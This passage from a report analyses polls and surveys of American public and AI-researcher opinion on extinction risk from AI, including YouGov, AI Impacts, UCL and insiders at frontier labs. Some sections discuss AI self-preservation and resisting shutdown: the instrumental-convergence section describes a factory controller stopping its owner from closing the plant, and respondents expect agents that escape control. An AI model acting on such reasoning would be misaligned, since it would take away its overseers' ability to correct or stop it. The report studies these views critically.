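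Prompted concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, while the Observatory's measure of unprompted awareness held steady or rose slightly. The first YouGov survey came less than two weeks after the open letter demanding a pause, when the news was covering the subject heavily. The publicity may have raised concern temporarily but left a more lasting association between AI and extinction. Ignorance does not easily explain the low point in 2024, because concern was higher, at 49 per cent, among people who said they knew a great deal about AI.

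The increase since then has followed political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares the company's 2023 results with those from September 2026. Concern rose from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but barely moved among conservatives, from 45 to 44. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide on a broader question, asked on 18–21 September 2026, with 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. The subject was not partisan in 2023, but by September 2026 President Trump had mocked the warnings and Senator Sanders had made them his cause, so some respondents may have answered out of political loyalty.

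Quinnipiac's 73 per cent comes from a poll of 1,202 adults on 24–27 September 2026, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. It combines the 38 per cent who were very concerned with the 35 per cent who were somewhat concerned. The question was easier to agree with than YouGov's because it asked about future AI systems that "could potentially threaten human survival", and a person can be somewhat concerned about a potential threat while thinking it remote. People in this majority also fear different things. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents. Many of the 73 per cent are therefore worried mainly about misuse and may never have considered loss of control.

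CBS News and YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. Most said they worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). That question concerns loss of control more directly, but harming people is a much lower bar than ending the human race. After the summer's break-ins, a respondent could have been thinking of a fairly minor harm.

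All these September polls came soon after alarming news. An Anthropic researcher had resigned early in the month, warning that AI could kill everyone, and Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September. The polling firm Public First began interviewing for Politico the next day, and The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) noted that the fieldwork coincided with headlines about those warnings. The decline after 2023 is a reason to wait before treating the new figures as settled opinion. Not every attitude moved with the news. In September, 53 per cent of Quinnipiac University's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same share as in its March poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which was conducted before the break-ins.

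Rethink Priorities observed that respondents who say they are "concerned" about AI causing human extinction may mean that it is likely, that it would be terrible, or that the thought makes them anxious. To isolate the anxiety, it asked how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society. It estimated that 72 per cent of American adults worried only a little or not at all. In the same month, YouGov found that 46 per cent were concerned about AI ending the human race, so much of that concern evidently did not carry over into daily worry.

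In March 2026, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, without naming AI, and 41 per cent were concerned. That was lower than the 46 per cent who had worried about AI alone in 2023, even though the broader question should logically have drawn at least as much concern, since it covers AI as well as other threats such as nuclear weapons. The surveys were three years apart, so the wording may not be the only cause of the difference. But people seem to respond to the picture that a word brings to mind, and "AI" brings a more vivid one than "a technology".

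### How likely people think it is

Polls vary even more on how likely people think extinction is than on how concerned they are. In April 2023, 44 per cent of Americans told YouGov that AI was very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. The same month, Rethink Priorities found that 22 per cent thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9 per cent within ten.

The main difference was the deadline. YouGov set none, so respondents could count a disaster a thousand years away. The scales differed too, but the drop from 22 to 9 per cent within one survey must come from the deadline, since nothing else about the question changed. A poll without a deadline therefore can't show whether people, like some AI researchers, expect the catastrophe in their own lifetimes.

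Rethink Priorities also checked whether people were hiding their real views for fear of looking unhinged or naive. It asked them to guess what share of other Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, on the theory that people report others' opinions more freely than their own. The median guess was 13 per cent and the average was 18, compared with the 9 per cent who said they believed it themselves. The gap may reflect embarrassment, or people may overestimate how many others hold this belief.

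In September 2026, Politico and Public First used a verbal scale to ask 2,064 adults about the risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. Seventeen per cent called this "almost certain", 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, for a total of 63 per cent with a margin of error of 2.2 points (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). That total included 70 per cent of Harris voters and 60 per cent of Trump voters, a smaller party gap than in YouGov's surveys. But "moderate risk" has no agreed size, so the 63 per cent may include one person who means a 5 per cent chance and another who means 40 per cent.

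The 17 per cent figure also deserves some suspicion. If one adult in six were nearly certain that AI would destroy humanity, more people would probably mention the subject when pollsters ask about their priorities. Online surveys of volunteers tend to inflate extreme answers, because some people click through without reading. In one such survey, a 2022 test by the Pew Research Center, 12 per cent of respondents under 30 claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Careless answers may account for a few percentage points of the "almost certain" group, and others may have chosen the phrase to express dread. The Blaze reported that Harris and Trump voters chose it equally often.

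People's ranking of AI risks is probably more reliable than any single percentage. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024), 400 registered American voters rated 18 AI scenarios, from economic instability to the collapse of civilisation, separately for likelihood and impact. They considered the existential scenarios much less likely than the economic and ethical ones, but much more damaging if they happened. These views are coherent, but a poll that asks only about concern would not separate likelihood from impact.

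### Belief without priority

The clearest measure of the gap between believing AI could end humanity and treating it as a priority comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, an American magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026. The magazine's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, while 6 per cent listed AI as one of their top two issues. Twenty-five per cent of all voters polled said extinction was likely but did not list AI.

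So only about 2 per cent of voters both expected extinction and gave AI priority. That is roughly 7 per cent of those who expected extinction, compared with between 5 and 6 per cent of other voters (about 4 in every 73). The published figures are rounded, so the small difference means little. As far as this poll shows, voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a leading issue. Most of the people who ranked AI highly did not expect extinction and must have had other concerns, such as jobs or data centres.

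The Argument's Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs think the danger of AI stays theoretical for people until they see it in their own lives. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade* would be unpopular, but how much it would hurt Republicans became clear only after the Supreme Court did it. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will make AI a priority. Their poll came before the break-ins, so it can't show whether those were enough to make AI a priority.

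The article's title claims that these voters "don't care", which the poll doesn't show. Some may have answered "likely" without meaning it, and others may have meant it but think nothing can be done. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a report on an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from rural Minnesota. His chief worry about AI is losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

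Voters may also leave AI off the list because the parties do not offer them a clear choice. Few Americans in the AP–NORC survey thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, though 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's performance on it. Even voters who care about AI can hardly base their vote on it if they can't tell which candidate would handle it better.

The same survey shows that asking how important each goal is can easily hide how people rank them. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting the country's workers. Respondents could give every goal the top rating without choosing between them. The Los Angeles Times presented the result to its readers as a national demand for human control of AI, but a question limited to two issues, like The Argument's, suggests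 that the public is more focused on other concerns.

### Jobs and children before extinction

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make Americans act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they showed 18 short messages to 1,063 people. There were three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

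They used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw four randomly chosen messages, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. On average, each message appeared three or four times per respondent and about 3,500 times across the whole sample. A message's score rises when people pick it as most compelling and falls when they pick it as least compelling, so a message picked equally often as each scores zero. This method avoids the problem with the AP–NORC question, where respondents could call everything very important.

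Of the six themes, jobs performed best, children did consistently well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk ranked worst or second-worst among most groups, and its best result was fourth, among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better, especially with Trump voters and the oldest respondents, so people responded to some catastrophic risks. They may find it easier to imagine a person using a weapon than a machine that nobody controls, which would fit Quinnipiac's finding that more people fear misuse.

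Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the result: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The last resembles Jain and Yank-Jacobs's view. The experiment tested none of the three, since it measured which messages people preferred, not why. A simpler possibility is that respondents doubted extinction would happen.

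The test has other limits. It ranks messages only against one another, so the weakest theme may still move some people. Each theme had only three messages, and one badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the whole mental health score. People also said what would make them act, but nobody checked whether they did. In focus groups, participants who cared deeply about their jobs rarely saw them as a reason for political action and often felt that retraining was their own responsibility. Even the winning theme might therefore produce few letters to Congress. Trippenbach and colleagues also want to mobilise the public on AI, and they ran their test nine months before the break-ins gave campaigners a concrete story to tell.

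Still, the ranking agrees with what pollsters have found by other methods. In a 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024, and TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026) describes job losses as the leading fear. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that people's worry about AI depended more on whether they expected it to do harm in general than on whether they expected it to cause extinction. If AI becomes a higher priority for voters, employment may be the reason. A government could then respond with a jobs programme without addressing the development of superintelligence.

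### Slowing down, pausing and banning

Opinions about what to do depend heavily on the options pollsters offer. In the AP–NORC survey, 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the speed was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. Three other polls from September 2026 asked what should be done.

| Poll | Choices | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | Four options for American AI companies, two of them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, or to slow down | Stop 30%, slow down 47% |
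| Politico and Public First, in The Express Tribune | AI is "good enough" and development should pause to reduce risks, or it should continue for the benefits | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI for a time and ban superintelligence permanently | Support 68%, oppose 25% |

CBS News also offered respondents a middle option and found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it altogether. Some gave competition with China as a reason not to stop.

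Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the bill that Sanders and Casar had just proposed. The bill had the support of 72 per cent of Democrats, 70 per cent of independents and 63 per cent of Republicans. But describing a single proposal and asking whether people support or oppose it can lead them to agree with whatever the interviewer puts forward, a tendency called acquiescence. Only 7 per cent of respondents took no side, although the bill was just days old. When Politico gave respondents a reason for each option, 22 per cent said they didn't know.

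The bill also combined two measures, so a voter who liked the temporary pause and had no view on superintelligence could support the package. The word "superintelligence" may also have drawn support that "AI" would not. The bill describes systems that surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut them down, which hardly anyone would defend, while Politico's version would have halted the development of something people already use. The 20-point difference in support thus reflects both the wording and a real difference between the policies, and the two polls don't show how much each contributed.

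An earlier pair of surveys better isolates the effect of wording. In April 2023, YouGov described the open letter's proposed pause in three different ways and found 58 to 61 per cent in favour. Rethink Priorities repeated the exercise in more neutral terms. One of YouGov's versions had mentioned more than 1,000 technology leaders who signed, while Rethink Priorities referred to "some" leaders and added that others disagreed. It found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent opposed. This suggests that neutral wording lowers support by seven to ten points. However, one of YouGov's versions had also included a short opposing statement and still drew 60 per cent support, so differences between the samples or the answer options may explain part of the gap.

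Small changes in how a poll describes AI can have large effects on the answers. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI to 805 respondents as "computers that can think for themselves", and just 9 per cent expected it to do more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities used a different description and more answer options and got 48 per cent. Its researchers could not say which change mattered most, though they suspected that Monmouth's phrase had made people imagine hostile machines. They also warned that polls on such a new and complicated subject risked collecting pseudo-opinions, answers people make up on the spot because someone has asked.

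Whatever the wording, none of these polls found more people in favour of continuing AI development at its present speed than of slowing or pausing it. When Quinnipiac asked about independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86 per cent were in favour. But support for an outright halt ranges from very few people to two-thirds, depending on the proposal and the alternatives. Lovely's claim that the public would never agree to build superintelligence fits the Data for Progress result but few of the others. Defenders of the AI companies could not claim public consent from these figures either, since 74 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders.

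Politico's figures also show that some people who see a risk of catastrophe do not choose a pause. Since 63 per cent of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity and 48 per cent chose a pause, at least 15 per cent saw that risk but did not choose a pause. They may have thought a pause unworkable, hoped for the benefits of AI, or answered one of the questions without much thought. None of them had heard experts argue both sides before answering, as citizens' forums on AI try to arrange.

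### Outside the United States

Nearly all of this evidence is American. Trippenbach and colleagues describe the best comparison with Europe, a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet 57 per cent were concerned about its effect on jobs and 60 per cent about its effect on human relationships, while only 31 per cent felt confident that it would benefit humanity. The gap between concern and priority is therefore not unique to American politics.

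Britain has a little more data. When the British government held its AI Safety Summit in the autumn of 2023, newspapers carried many warnings about human survival. Yet only 18 per cent of Britons said such risks were the first thing AI brought to mind, while half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs and society, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. In a British survey with an open question much like the Observatory's, about 9 per cent named AI, about as many as named natural disasters and far fewer than the 58 per cent who named climate change. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the warnings of September 2026, reports that worry has grown since, but this includes worry about much besides extinction.

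Europeans view AI at work more favourably than Americans do. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a 2025 Eurobarometer survey in which more than 60 per cent of Europeans viewed robots and AI in the workplace positively, although 84 per cent wanted the technology carefully managed. They suggest that stronger labour protection may explain some of the difference. Job loss, the theme that moves Americans most, might therefore move Europeans less.

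Comparable polls from Asia, Africa and Latin America are hard to find. The Lloyd's Register Foundation's World Risk Poll has asked people in more than 100 countries whether AI will mostly help or mostly harm people in their country over the next 20 years. People who fear losing their jobs and people who fear human extinction would both answer "harm", so the poll can't separate the two groups. The lack of data matters most for China, whose government would have to agree to any slowdown along with that of the United States, and for the many countries that have no influence over either government.

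## What AI researchers and developers know and believe

AI researchers' answers about risk, like the public's, depend on how the question is asked. When one survey asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction, or something comparable, about half the respondents put it at 10 per cent or more. When another asked an open question about what worried respondents most about AI, about 3 per cent mentioned existential risk. Both results can be right, because only the first survey specifically asked about that danger.

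### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran its Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 survey, it contacted about 20,000 people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and 2,778 responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who received this version of the question gave a median answer of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to Kestin and Soares. The mean was higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

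According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the group's methods, the other respondents were randomly given one of two variants of the question. The median answer was also 5 per cent for the variant that asked only about the next 100 years, but 10 per cent for the one that asked about disasters caused by human inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could end humanity, so this narrower question should have drawn lower answers. Like YouGov's respondents, who worried less about "a technology" than about AI, researchers seem to give more weight to a danger they can picture.

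AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports the main figures.

| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,778 | 2,052 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 10% |
| Mean probability | 16.2% | 18.3% |
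| Year by which machines have an even chance of outdoing people at every task | 2047 | 2042 |

The doubling of the median overstates the change in researchers' views, since the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 per cent when only a few of them change their minds. Across all three versions of the 2024 question, 51 per cent of researchers answered 10 per cent or more. If two in every hundred had answered 5 per cent instead, the median would probably have stayed at 5.

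The answers vary more than either average suggests. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports the 2024 estimates of the chance of an outcome about as bad as extinction. The 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles were 1, 10 and 25 per cent, and some answers were as high as 100. Three-quarters of the respondents therefore agree that the chance is at least 1 per cent, although Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

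Researchers have no past cases of extinction caused by AI from which to calculate these probabilities, and their other forecasts do not inspire much confidence. In the 2024 survey, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2098. A machine that beat people at every task could presumably do every job, and the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the 56-year gap. If a change of wording can move a forecast by half a century, the difference between estimates of 5 and 10 per cent shouldn't carry much weight.

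Despite their high estimates of the risk, researchers disagreed about how fast AI should be developed. In the 2024 survey, 34 per cent said a faster global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29 per cent chose the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one. The share who wanted development to go much slower had risen from 5 to 9 per cent since 2023. A larger share, 72 per cent, wanted more research on AI safety. Many experts also expect large benefits. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 56 per cent of AI experts thought AI would be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of American adults.

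*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted since the earlier survey, but the two results do not form a trend, because a researcher might want faster progress in AI generally and slower progress on the most powerful systems.

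### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer reading the answers and sorting them into categories by hand.

| Worry | Share of 3,718 answers |
|---|---|
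| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Non-experts misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Lack of public involvement | 0.1% |

The subtitle of Karanam's article answers the title's question with "Our survey suggests not". That goes further than the evidence, because respondents named only their greatest worry. Suppose Tomás, who trains AI models to read X-rays, thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of wiping out humanity at some point, but is certain that criminals and governments are already using it to hurt people. Asked what worries him most, he writes "bad people using it". UCL would count him under malicious use, even though his 5 per cent would have put him at the median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

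Actual researchers answered much as Tomás does. AI Impacts also asked its 2024 respondents how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. Eighty-three per cent said the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 per cent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46 per cent said so of a powerful AI with badly set goals, yet half the respondents put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. The 46 per cent is far above UCL's 3.4 per cent because AI Impacts named the scenario, and prompting raises concern among experts as it does among the public.

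UCL's categories also split worries that belong together. Someone who feared that people would lose control of AI might be counted under alignment and control or under existential risk, depending on the phrasing. The shares in the full list add up to about 137 per cent, so some answers must fall under more than one category, and these two together cover between 4.0 and 7.4 per cent of respondents. Even the higher figure is below the share for malicious use. Karanam is therefore right that most researchers were thinking about what people do with AI now. The proportion who named existential risk was about the same in universities and in industry.

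Only about four of the 3,718 people said that the lack of public involvement worried them most. One complained that companies deploy AI systems without asking the public's opinion. Roughly 200 worried that the public misunderstands AI. The UCL question was about AI, not who should decide, so the answers do not show that researchers oppose giving the public a say. But evidently few researchers were thinking about whether the public had been asked.

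In a third study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each answered both kinds of question. In this Delphi study, held in late 2025, they rated risks anonymously, saw how the others reasoned, and revised their ratings over three rounds. They judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if AI development continued as usual. With practical safeguards, they judged that five risks would still exceed that level, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power.

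Those figures sound more alarming than the AI Impacts results, but "catastrophe" here meant anything from a million deaths to a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, which a single hurricane can cause. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that when the experts chose their three greatest concerns, weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 per cent, while dangerous capabilities, the category closest to loss of control, had 21.6 per cent. These experts expected catastrophes from many sources, most of them involving AI under human control.

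### Who answers, and who pays

Critics of AI Impacts doubt that the people who answer its surveys are representative of those it invites. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 wave. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought many of them were written from a doomer's point of view. For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines better than people at every task would eventually exist, which not every researcher believes. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part and regretted it, because the questions encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored her invitation, as she usually does when strangers email her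 asking for more work. She suspected that junior people who get less email were over-represented.

The group's funding adds to the suspicion. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has come to regard AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, answers that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please any particular donor. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, who receive about 50 dollars each. She has also written at length about the arguments against AI causing extinction. The donors' interests may well explain why the survey asks about extinction, but not why researchers who were free to answer zero gave such high numbers, unless the questions led them to.

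AI Impacts has a reasonable defence against the charge of selection bias. Its 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent finished the survey, so few can have quit because they objected to it. The most convincing check excludes everyone who had thought about smarter-than-human machines more than "a little". The remaining respondents, who had at most discussed the subject a few times and were unlikely to have joined the survey to promote a cause, also gave a median estimate of 5 per cent.

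This check addresses bias from enthusiasts who rush to answer, but not from sceptics like Dietterich who stay away. AI Impacts guesses from a tiny poll of non-respondents that perhaps 10 per cent of them declined because of their opinions, though it thinks the true share is lower. In 2023 about 17,200 of the 20,000 people invited did not respond. Suppose 1,720 of them, or 10 per cent, were sceptics who would all have answered zero, and the rest would have answered like the people who did respond. The median for all 20,000 would then be roughly the 45th percentile of the actual responses, which AI Impacts says was 5 per cent, the same as the 2023 median.

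The 2024 median of 10 per cent would fail the same test, because only 51 per cent of respondents gave an estimate that high. If nonrespondents differed from respondents more than the test assumes, the whole estimate could be wrong. Without any assumption about nonrespondents, the 2024 wave establishes only that about 760 of the nearly 20,000 invited researchers put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10 per cent or more. That is still far too many for the concern to be confined to a few company heads.

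The UCL survey probably had a lower response rate than AI Impacts' surveys. AI Impacts describes a 2025 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues as 53 per cent larger than its own 2023 wave, which would mean about 4,250 respondents. This appears to be the UCL survey, and AI Impacts puts its response rate at 4 per cent. AI Impacts is judging a rival, but anyone who distrusts its results because of a response rate of 10 or 15 per cent has more reason to distrust a survey with a rate of 4 per cent.

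Another objection is that people who write "5 per cent" may only mean "very unlikely". In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, some participants saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their estimates in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would round it to 0 or 1, not 5, and that many respondents gave much higher numbers. It also knows of only one study that has found the effect.

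AI Impacts concedes that its wording is open to different interpretations. Respondents can answer 10 per cent whether they have in mind everyone dying or people surviving as powerless dependants of machines. Based on some respondents' comments, the group suspects that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the total. Headlines reporting that researchers see a 5 or 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone therefore overstate the survey's findings.

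### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

One explanation for the disagreement is that unworried researchers have never studied the arguments. The test case is instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and remove obstacles. A shutdown is one such obstacle, so a system could resist it even if nobody had programmed it to value its own survival. If the controller of Wiener's bottle factory could plan ahead, its instruction to maximise output would give it a reason to stop the owner from closing the plant, since closure would end production.

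The argument applies only to a system that pursues a goal over time and can foresee obstacles, so sceptics can accept its logic but deny that current AI works that way. One expert quoted in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) wrote that today's language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives".

Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and received 111 responses. Most of the people on the mailing list had written papers for NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, about 100 were doctoral students, and about 20 were LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge AI safety fellowship that also funded the survey. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent in AI safety.

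Respondents' beliefs fell into two clusters, though these were tendencies rather than separate camps. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own and could always be turned off, and that warnings of catastrophe were exaggerated. They also wanted more capable AI sooner. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation. Seventy-eight per cent of the sample agreed that technical researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43 per cent said such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

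In Field's survey, 21 per cent of respondents said they knew the concept of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, about 16 per cent knew a little about it, and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. The paper's abstract differs from these detailed results, stating that only 21 per cent had heard of the concept. Respondents who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research.

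The correlation between knowing the concept and calling the risks overstated was weak (−0.23), with only about 5 per cent of the variation shared between the two answers. Safety researchers may explain much of this link by themselves, since they know the vocabulary and many chose their careers because they were worried about the risks. The sample included no more than about ten of them, but they could make up a large share of the 23 or so people who knew the concept well or fairly well.

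Cause and effect could also run the other way, since researchers who find the danger plausible have more reason to read about it. In Field's data, the more worried respondents also knew slightly less about practical machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that people fear AI because they don't understand how it works. Either pattern can result from who chose to answer, and Field acknowledges that people interested in safety may have been keener to take part.

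An experiment within the survey tested more directly whether ignorance of the arguments causes low concern. Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four short texts. Three warned of technological danger, including one by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly among those who read the warnings, but by too little to rule out chance. Only 87 people took part, and each read for under five minutes, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Newcomers at the Harvard event were easier to persuade, but they had chosen to come and hear the case.

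The larger AI Impacts sample gives the best evidence against Field's explanation. People who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer as everyone else, and those who had thought about them a great deal gave similar or slightly higher numbers. Experts can also accept an argument without knowing the term for it. Most of Field's respondents barely knew the term for the argument that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, yet 51 per cent agreed with it. Field's survey does show that many people who know how to build AI have not studied the arguments about losing control of it, so their confidence or alarm often does not come from weighing those arguments.

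### Inside the frontier developers

The staff of frontier developers are harder to survey. AI Impacts thinks its 2024 survey under-represents them, because their employers now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its sample. In 2023 the group found a median estimate of at least 5 per cent among researchers in both industry and universities, but "industry" includes bank fraud teams as well as OpenAI. None of these results isolates frontier developers' staff, so most of what outsiders know about their views comes from individuals who decided to speak.

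Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years training models there and at OpenAI. In posts on X, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that executives who sound calm in the press express fear in private. One of the posts had more than 24 million views within two days. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that his former colleague Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to make AI systems follow human values, publicly agreed with him the same week. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

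Other insiders gave numerical estimates of the risk. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* summarises the interviews in Czech. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists further estimates and the conditions attached to them.

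| Person | Employer | Chance of extinction | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% | Within the next decade |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | No deadline given |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | No deadline given |
| Marcus Williams | OpenAI | 70%, as reported | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

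The estimates are not comparable. Williams described a world in which governments do nothing, so he could think extinction much less likely in the world he expects. The timeframes also change in retelling. Hubinger was speaking of the next ten years, but a summary at the top of the L.A. Times article changed this to "this decade", which had less than three and a half years left. The recurring 10 per cent figure is not based on a hidden calculation. According to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it.

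Some people with inside knowledge take the danger seriously enough to say so under their own names, and Coxon gave up a job over it, but these statements don't show how many of their colleagues agree. Palisade says its sample is not representative. It found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and members of safety teams are over-represented. Signatures on an open letter, such as the employees' *Pacing the Frontier* of July 2026, have the same limitation. Engineers who think the fear is overblown have little reason to give interviews about it, and those who are frightened may keep quiet to protect their careers.

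Coxon's account distinguishes between OpenAI and Anthropic more than his best-known sentence does. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were caught in a race. If he is right, awareness differs considerably between two companies that build very similar systems, and Anthropic's greater awareness has not made it leave the race.

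Some readers suspect that talk of extinction is meant to advertise how powerful the product is. Coxon denied that it was a marketing stunt. When the subject came up in her interview, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her salary. The suspicion is more plausible for an executive about to sell shares than for someone who resigns and accuses two former employers of gambling with people's lives. It also doesn't explain the AI Impacts results, since most of the researchers surveyed have no frontier model to sell.

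People who share this fear disagree about whether to keep working at AI companies. Nanda, who puts the risk at 10 per cent or more and calls that absurdly high, told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI needed real government oversight. Irving considers Amodei's call for a slower pace inadequate. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate how much they depend on one another's cooperation, and that any of them could stop on its own.

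## What legislators and officials know

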